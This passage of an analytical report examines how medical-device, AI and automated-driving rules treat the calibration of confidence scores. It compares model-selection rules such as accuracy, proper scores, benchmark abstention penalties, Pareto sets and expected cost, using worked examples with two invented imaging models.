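The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for medical software do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The later date applies to imaging software that needs an outside body's assessment under the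 EU's medical device rules, as most diagnostic software does.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and manufacturers must declare that level and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. It does not mention calibration or specify which metrics are relevant, so a manufacturer could declare only sensitivity and specificity.

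Article 13 is a better legal argument for calibration. It requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for its users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If software displays "malignant, 97%" and such answers are right only 70% of the time, a hospital could reasonably argue that its doctors cannot interpret the output correctly. A manufacturer might reply that a warning in the manual is enough. No court has ruled on this yet, because the duty does not apply until 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would no longer apply to them directly.

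Until then, the relevant EU law is the Medical Device Regulation. It requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state "the limits of accuracy". It doesn't mention the calibration of predicted probabilities either.

### TRIPOD+AI and Metrics Reloaded

Researchers get more explicit advice from *TRIPOD+AI* (2024), a 27-item checklist by Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues for papers on models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Authors should specify how they measured performance, and the checklist gives "discrimination, calibration, clinical utility" as examples. They should also describe any recalibration and report results for important subgroups, with confidence intervals.

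*TRIPOD+AI* covers how to report a study and sets no standard for the model, so a paper can follow every item and still report that its model is badly overconfident. That report would still help a hospital see the problem before buying. Many journals ask authors to submit a reporting checklist like this one, but companies don't have to publish papers about their products.

*Metrics Reloaded* (2024), by Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and a large international group of experts, helps researchers choose measures for image analysis. Researchers first record the details of their task in a "problem fingerprint", including what the clinic needs, how common each label is and what kind of output the model gives. The recommended measures depend on these details. Calibration is one property to consider, and researchers should measure it when users will rely on the predicted probabilities, as with a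 tool that estimates the chance of cancer. They may not need to measure it for a tool that only outlines organs for a surgeon.

This condition fits the decisions described earlier better than a universal rule would, but it leaves the choice to developers, who may not know how a hospital will use their model's scores.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The most important new driving rule is UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026. It is not yet in force. Under a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months, so it could take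 effect at the end of January 2027.

A manufacturer will have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the draft requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and sets no fixed test procedures. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road.

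The regulation therefore has no calibration test that a detector must pass. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". An approval authority could still ask about calibration. If a manufacturer claims in its safety case that the car slows down whenever the detector's confidence scores are low, the authority can ask for evidence that the scores are low when the detector is likely to be wrong.

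The subject has at least come up in the UN talks. The documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* include a Chinese paper from March 2026 on evaluating the uncertainty of object detectors. Later proposals mostly take a different approach. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI through companies' internal processes, which would avoid AI test procedures for each product. Japan raised the difficulties of end-to-end systems, in which a single model performs the whole driving task. Such a system may have no separate detector whose scores an authority could check.

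The European Commission presented research on safety indicators, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. These figures measure discrimination, and the indicators describe how a vehicle moves rather than how confident its software is. Monitoring these indicators might reveal frequent near misses but not whether an overconfident detector caused them.

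The EU has had its own binding rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex calls for documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users. Manufacturers that rely on simulation must also assess the uncertainty of its results, but this concerns how well the simulator matches reality, not the calibration of a detector's scores. The AI Act's articles on accuracy and information do not apply directly to cars.

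The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the guidance, including safety cases, testing methods and data monitoring, but none is specifically about calibration or confidence.

### Voluntary vehicle standards

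Engineers also use industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the vehicle has failed. Its aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". An example of such an insufficiency is a camera system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. Overconfidence can contribute to this behaviour, but the standard sets no limit for calibration error.

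ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". An inflated confidence score that outweighs a radar warning would count as an output insufficiency. But the published scope defines the risk by the vehicle's behaviour and does not mention calibration.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It gives assessors many topics to check, including perception and machine learning, but deliberately sets no pass marks for performance. A company could claim in its safety case that pedestrian scores are calibrated to within five percentage points in rain, and would then have to supply evidence and keep checking the claim in use, but it could also argue for safety without such a claim.

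The table separates binding rules from advice.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of calibration |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation on cancer diagnosis software | Binding | Not mentioned; requires diagnostic accuracy |
| FDA draft guidance | Advice | Recommended mainly for risk scores |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not mentioned for predicted probabilities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, but not applicable to medical devices before August 2028 | Not mentioned; outputs must be interpretable |
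| *TRIPOD+AI* | Advice | Named as something to report |
| *Metrics Reloaded* | Advice | Recommended when users rely on probabilities |
| EU rule on fully automated vehicles | Binding | No calibration test; requires evidence of vehicle safety |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | No calibration test; requires a safety case |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | No required level |

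### Should regulators require a calibration test?

The best argument for a compulsory calibration test is that a displayed probability is a claim about the product. Regulators already check manufacturers' claims about sensitivity, and a doctor who reads "97%" on a screen relies on that number at least as directly as on a sensitivity figure. Users cannot easily detect overconfidence themselves, since most people in the city photograph experiment did not notice that their AI was overconfident.

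For many products, the test would also cost little because a validation study already produces a score and a reference diagnosis for every patient. If FDA's hypothetical product displayed probabilities, its 25,000 patients would form ten groups of 2,500, enough to measure the frequency of disease in each group with a standard error of at most one percentage point. Without a requirement, companies have little reason to publish such results, since buyers mostly compare accuracy and calibration has limited effect on most benchmark scores.

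Opponents can point out that nobody has agreed on a pass mark for calibration, and that any simple one would give wrong results for some models. If the limit on expected calibration error (ECE) were 0.05, sampling bias could make a perfectly calibrated model fail in a small study, while a model that gave every scan the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would pass. Manufacturers could choose such uninformative scores in order to pass, instead of scores that help doctors find mistakes.

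A single test would also be too strict for some products, such as triage software that only ranks scans, and too lax for others.

A model that was well calibrated in the approval study can also be poorly calibrated at a hospital where the disease is rarer, so a certificate could give false reassurance. The hospital might need to recalibrate the model, but a manufacturer cannot always let users alter an authorised device. FDA's draft mentions a possible solution, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future modifications and gets them authorised together with the device. A plan for refitting a temperature or an intercept on each hospital's cases could fit this format, if the company also specified how many cases it needs and how it would check the result.

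These objections are strong against a universal pass mark but much weaker against a duty to disclose. A regulator could require any product that displays a probability to come with a calibration curve with confidence intervals, the prevalence in the test data and separate results for important subgroups. No one would have to agree on a threshold, and products that don't display a probability would be exempt. A hospital adopting the product could compare its own results with the curve, although the curve would not guarantee good calibration there.

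A separate calibration test is harder to justify in driving, because passengers don't see a detector's scores and engineers can compensate for a known bias elsewhere in the system. It makes more sense to tie the requirement to the safety case. A manufacturer whose car uses probabilities to decide when to brake should show that those probabilities are correct in the weather and traffic where the car will drive.

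## How should calibration be weighed when choosing a model?

Since no regulator sets a minimum level of calibration, hospitals and carmakers have to decide how much it should count. The best approach is to recalibrate every candidate and choose the one with the lowest expected harm from errors in the intended use. A buyer who doesn't yet know how it will use the confidence scores can compare log loss or Brier scores after recalibration instead. Accuracy alone is enough only if nobody will use the confidence scores and all errors are about equally harmful.

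### The choice between models A and B

The choice between the two invented models from the first section depends heavily on the rule used. Model A is right on 920 of 1,000 scans and always gives a confidence of 0.99. Model B is right on 890. It gives a confidence of 0.95 on 800 scans and 0.65 on the other 200, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The last column of the table shows the choice after a fitted temperature lowers A's confidence to 0.92.

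| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice | Choice after recalibrating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.920 | 0.890 | A | A |
| Highest value of accuracy minus ECE | 0.850 | 0.890 | B | A |
| ECE of at most 0.05, then highest accuracy | Fails | Passes | B | A |
| Lowest log loss | 0.378 | 0.288 | B | A (0.279) |
| Lowest Brier score | 0.0785 | 0.0835 | A | A (0.0736) |
| Pareto set for accuracy and ECE | Stays in | Stays in | Both | A |
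| Fewest errors if the model reads every scan | 80 | 110 | A | A |
| Fewest errors left if a doctor reads 200 scans | About 64 | 40 | B | B |

A model belongs to the Pareto set unless another candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Before recalibration, model A has higher accuracy and model B has lower ECE, so both belong to the set.

After recalibration, B is the better choice only if a doctor reads 200 of the scans. The hospital can send the doctor the 200 scans that B scores at 0.65, which leaves 40 errors among the other 800. A gives every scan the same score at any temperature, so the hospital has to pick 200 at random. The doctor then catches only about 16 of A's 80 errors, which leaves about 64.

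### Accuracy alone

Accuracy is easy to measure and understand, and it suits a product that shows only a label. But it can make a model look worse after its probabilities have improved. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model that had understated the risk of cancer. All the strictly proper measures improved, but most of the improper summary measures of classification became much worse, and a hospital that relied on those would have chosen the uncorrected version. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, as expected when more women exceed a fixed risk threshold.

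Ranking models by accuracy also rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why chatbots state falsehoods so confidently. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is better than the zero for abstaining, however small p is. A model that answers "I don't know" when its confidence is low will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

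Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading instructions might still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contains a falsehood. The researchers doubt that extra tests for false statements will help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

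Greater accuracy will not remove the problem because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, there are some questions that no model can answer. If a photograph could show either a mole or a melanoma, for instance, no model can tell from the photograph which it is.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

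p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Net benefit uses the same factor to weigh false positives. Some exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The next table shows how models A and B score under this rule before any recalibration. Each model answers when its confidence is above t and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

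| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 920 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 840 | 780 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 680 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −600 | 0 |

At t = 0.9, B scores higher than A because it declines its 200 low-confidence scans. At t = 0.95, A should decline every scan because it is right only 92% of the time, but it is overconfident, so it answers them all and loses 600 points.

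One objection is that the penalties are arbitrary. In this example, A leads at every threshold below 0.8 and B leads at higher ones, so the choice of threshold determines which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues concede that thresholds may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random". They consider penalties based on real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They reply that a model can adapt to a threshold if it is told what the threshold is, so one model could be the best at all of them. A leaderboard could also publish results for several thresholds. The objection is weaker for a hospital buying a single product, since it knows roughly how much harm its own errors cause.

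Developers can also tune a model's confidence to a particular benchmark. They might train it to say "I don't know" to the kinds of question it usually fails there, without making it any better at recognising doubtful cases in a clinic. Hiding the questions and varying the thresholds would make this harder but not impossible. Accuracy benchmarks have the same weakness, so it makes more sense to test models on local cases than to ignore confidence.

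The proposal also treats all errors alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It would penalize calling a melanoma a mole as heavily as calling a mole a melanoma. Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, but not how much of chatbots' overconfidence comes from benchmarks.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum combines several measures into one ranking, which is convenient when there are dozens of candidates. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks cervical cell classifiers by the average of eight measures, including accuracy, AUROC, ECE, the Brier score and log loss. It weights them equally to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability or introducing subjective preferences.

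Equal weights also express a preference. In the comparison of A and B, subtracting ECE from accuracy treats one percentage point of calibration error as canceling out one point of accuracy. If ECE had a weight below about 0.43, A would score higher than B instead. No fact about the scans or the patients determines which weight is right. Some of the eight measures also overlap, because the Brier score and log loss already reflect both calibration and the number of errors.

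The method of putting the measures on a common scale can matter as much as the weights. One common method gives the best candidate 1 and the worst 0 on each measure. If A and B are the only candidates, each gets one 1 and one 0, so they tie. Adding a third model can break the tie in either direction, even if nobody would buy that model. If the third model has an accuracy of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.35, A's average becomes 0.90 and B's 0.63. If it instead has an accuracy of 0.62 and an ECE of 0.07, A's average is 0.50 and B's is 0.95.

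A sum of accuracy and ECE also does not show whether a model's scores are informative. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration methods can look as good as the best ones when researchers report too few measures. For example, giving all of B's scans a score of 0.89 would leave its accuracy and ECE unchanged but raise its log loss from 0.288 to 0.347.

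### Different weights for abstaining and forced decisions

One version of the weighted sum lets the weight depend on the use. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, and Manchingal (2025) develops it in the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*. It applies to networks that can give a range of probabilities, such as 0.5 to 0.8 for melanoma, instead of a single number. The score, which should be low, is

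distance from the truth + λ × imprecision

The distance is between the true label and the nearest corner of the network's set of possible probabilities. Imprecision grows with the size of that set, and λ is the weight given to imprecision.

Manchingal recommends a low λ for a system that may abstain, such as one that sorts drone images of diseased crops and can send unclear ones to a person, and a high λ for a system that must decide, such as a self-driving car. In an invented example, one model has a distance of 0.031 and an imprecision of 0.385, and another has a distance of 0.398 and an imprecision of 0.009. With λ = 0.1, their scores are 0.07 and 0.40, so the first model is better because its score is lower. With λ = 2, the scores are 0.80 and 0.42, so the second is better.

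Choosing differently for the two situations makes sense, but the formula can give odd results. The thesis reports average distances and imprecision for several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When I apply the formula to these figures with λ = 0.1, an evidential network that is right on 59.1% of images scores 0.23, which is better than the 0.40 for a network that is right on 93.5%. This happens because the evidential network's sets are so wide that one corner is nearly always close to the right answer.

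Manchingal acknowledges that high values of λ may have the opposite fault of favouring overconfident models that give a single probability for each label, since these have zero imprecision. For such models, the formula reduces to ordinary log loss whatever the value of λ, so it adds nothing to a comparison of standard classifiers.

The driving example is also doubtful. A car has to act, but it can slow down when the probabilities are unclear, and this is harder if the detector's output doesn't reflect its uncertainty. The experiments used digits and small photographs, not images of crops or roads.

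### Minimum standards

A minimum calibration standard is useful when a product displays probabilities that doctors will take at face value. Without one, a model with badly misleading probabilities could be chosen because it is slightly more accurate. After their ultrasound audit, Song and colleagues recommend separate acceptance criteria for calibration, for ranking errors and for recognising unfamiliar scans.

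However, ECE's upward bias can make even a perfectly calibrated model fail a limit of 0.05 on a test set of only 100 scans, so the test set has to be large enough. A buyer should also retest overconfident candidates after recalibration, since they may then pass, as model A does in the first table.

A system that rejects some cases can meet a calibration standard by rejecting cases it would have gotten right. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) describes a method that rejects some inputs and recalibrates the scores for the rest. On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, the method tended to reject the more confident predictions, which were also more often right. ECE on the remaining images could therefore improve while accuracy on them fell. For such systems, a calibration standard needs to come with requirements for accuracy and for the share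 of cases the system keeps.

One can also reverse the rule by setting a minimum accuracy and then choosing the model with the lowest ECE. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) tests this for models that will be used on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, the best classifier that relied only on stable cues could reach 75% accuracy on familiar data. When the researchers required more than that, accuracy on unfamiliar data dropped sharply, evidently because the last few points of accuracy came from cues that did not hold elsewhere. A hospital group with labelled scans from several sites could use the same approach to look for a model that will work at a new site.

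### One proper score

Log loss and the Brier score account for both errors and calibration, so the buyer doesn't have to invent a weighting between them. The best evidence that choosing by such a score helps comes from survival analysis, a field that predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 49 datasets, choosing each method's settings in three ways and then measuring the results on separate test data.

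The usual criterion in this field is the C-index, which, like AUROC, measures only how well a model ranks cases. The main alternative was the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over time. The table shows what changed when the researchers chose models by the integrated Brier score instead of the C-index.

| Method | Change in integrated Brier score (negative is better) | Change in C-index (positive is better) |
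|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −0.083 | +0.001 |
| SurvTRACE | −0.068 | +0.002 |
| DeepHit | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| DeepSurv | −0.020 | +0.009 |
| CoxTime | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest | −0.001 | 0.000 |

An improvement of 0.083 is large, given that always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. A separate measure of calibration error fell by about 92% for XGBoost and 86% for SurvTRACE. The largest drop in C-index was 0.009. Flexible methods gained the most, probably because some of their settings give extreme probabilities that the C-index does not penalize. Gradient boosting and random forests hardly changed.

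The study used tables of measurements, not images, so the gain may differ in size for scans or street scenes. Recalibrating the models chosen by C-index might also have narrowed the gap. Still, the study gives buyers little reason to expect much worse discrimination if they choose by a proper score.

A single proper score may not suit the buyer's purpose, though. When Dening and colleagues chose settings by the integrated Brier score or the C-index, the models predicted event times better than a simple baseline only about half the time. Choosing by the error in predicted time raised this to 72% but made the probabilities of several methods worse. Similarly, model A has a lower log loss than model B after recalibration, but B leaves fewer errors if a doctor reads 200 scans.

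A buyer who knows the relevant range of risk thresholds can give more weight to a model's performance in that range. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) compares risk models with almost identical AUROCs but different calibration. One model was poorly calibrated among low-risk patients, where the threshold for the clinical decision lay. Giving that range more weight strengthened the evidence against the model.

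### Pareto sets

A Pareto set shows the buyer the trade-offs without using weights. However, it may leave several candidates, and it does not protect against faults that its measures do not cover.

A study of bridge inspections, again from outside medicine and driving, shows how serious such a fault can be. In *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models*, Yasuno, Kobayashi and Sakaguchi (2026) predicted how the condition of bridge parts would change between inspections. They compared four ways of rescaling the inputs, such as a bridge's age and traffic, and kept the Pareto set for accuracy and computing time. In three of the ten categories, the set included Box-Cox, which was fast but gave very poor probabilities.

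| Category | Test cases | Box-Cox accuracy | Box-Cox log loss | Log loss of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | 1,995 | 0.483 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Cross girder | 275 | 0.396 | 16.6 | 3.0–3.4 |
| Slope protection | 38 | 0.474 | 13.8 | 1.3 |

Box-Cox's log loss was about 5 to 11 times as high as the other methods', although its accuracy was within 0.03 of theirs. In the slope protection category, accuracy was identical and log loss differed more than tenfold, but this category had only 38 test cases. The researchers treated any probability below 10⁻¹² as 10⁻¹², so a single case could add at most 27.6 to the total before averaging. A log loss of 13.8 could therefore mean that the model gave almost no probability to the actual outcome in half of the cases.

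Yasuno and colleagues deliberately left log loss out of the rule to show what accuracy and speed would miss. For practical use, they recommend accepting a faster method only if its accuracy is no lower and its log loss is not materially worse. They also warn that they chose methods on the same test data they used to report accuracy, which makes the results look too good. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for model selection, avoids this overlap by choosing models on validation data and reporting macro-F1, ECE and log loss on separate test data. A hospital can do the same by setting aside some of its labelled scans until it has chosen a model.

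### Expected cost in use

Expected cost accounts for what happens after the model gives its answer. Suppose a hospital can have a doctor review any scan, and the doctor is always right. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 scans, measured in reviews, if the hospital sends a scan to the doctor whenever a review seems worthwhile based on the model's score.

| Cost of one error, in reviews | A, uncorrected | A, recalibrated | B |
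|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 240 | 320 |
| 10 | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When an error costs as much as 10 reviews, B is cheaper because the hospital pays for 200 reviews and 40 errors with B, compared with 80 errors and no reviews with A. When an error costs as much as 30 reviews, the doctor should read every scan, so B and recalibrated A cost the same. Without recalibration, A costs much more, because a hospital relying on its score of 0.99 would wrongly skip every review until an error cost as much as 100 reviews.

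This rule needs an estimate of the costs, which people may dispute and which can change, but the estimate can be rough. B is cheaper when an error costs as much as 5 to 20 reviews, and recalibrated A is cheaper below 5. A hospital confident that its figure lies within one of these ranges doesn't need an exact value. If the number of reviews is fixed instead, B leaves fewer errors when the doctor can read more than about 111 of the 1,000 scans.

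A carmaker can compare the harm from needless braking with the harm from missed obstacles in the same way, but must do so separately for different speeds and traffic conditions.

In medicine, the assumption that the doctor is always right is least realistic for ambiguous scans. If B's 200 doubtful scans are ones on which experts disagree, the doctor will get some of them wrong. B's advantage of 24 errors disappears if the doctor's accuracy on those scans is 12 percentage points lower than on 200 random scans. A hospital should therefore test how well its own doctors read a model's doubtful scans before crediting the model for referring them.
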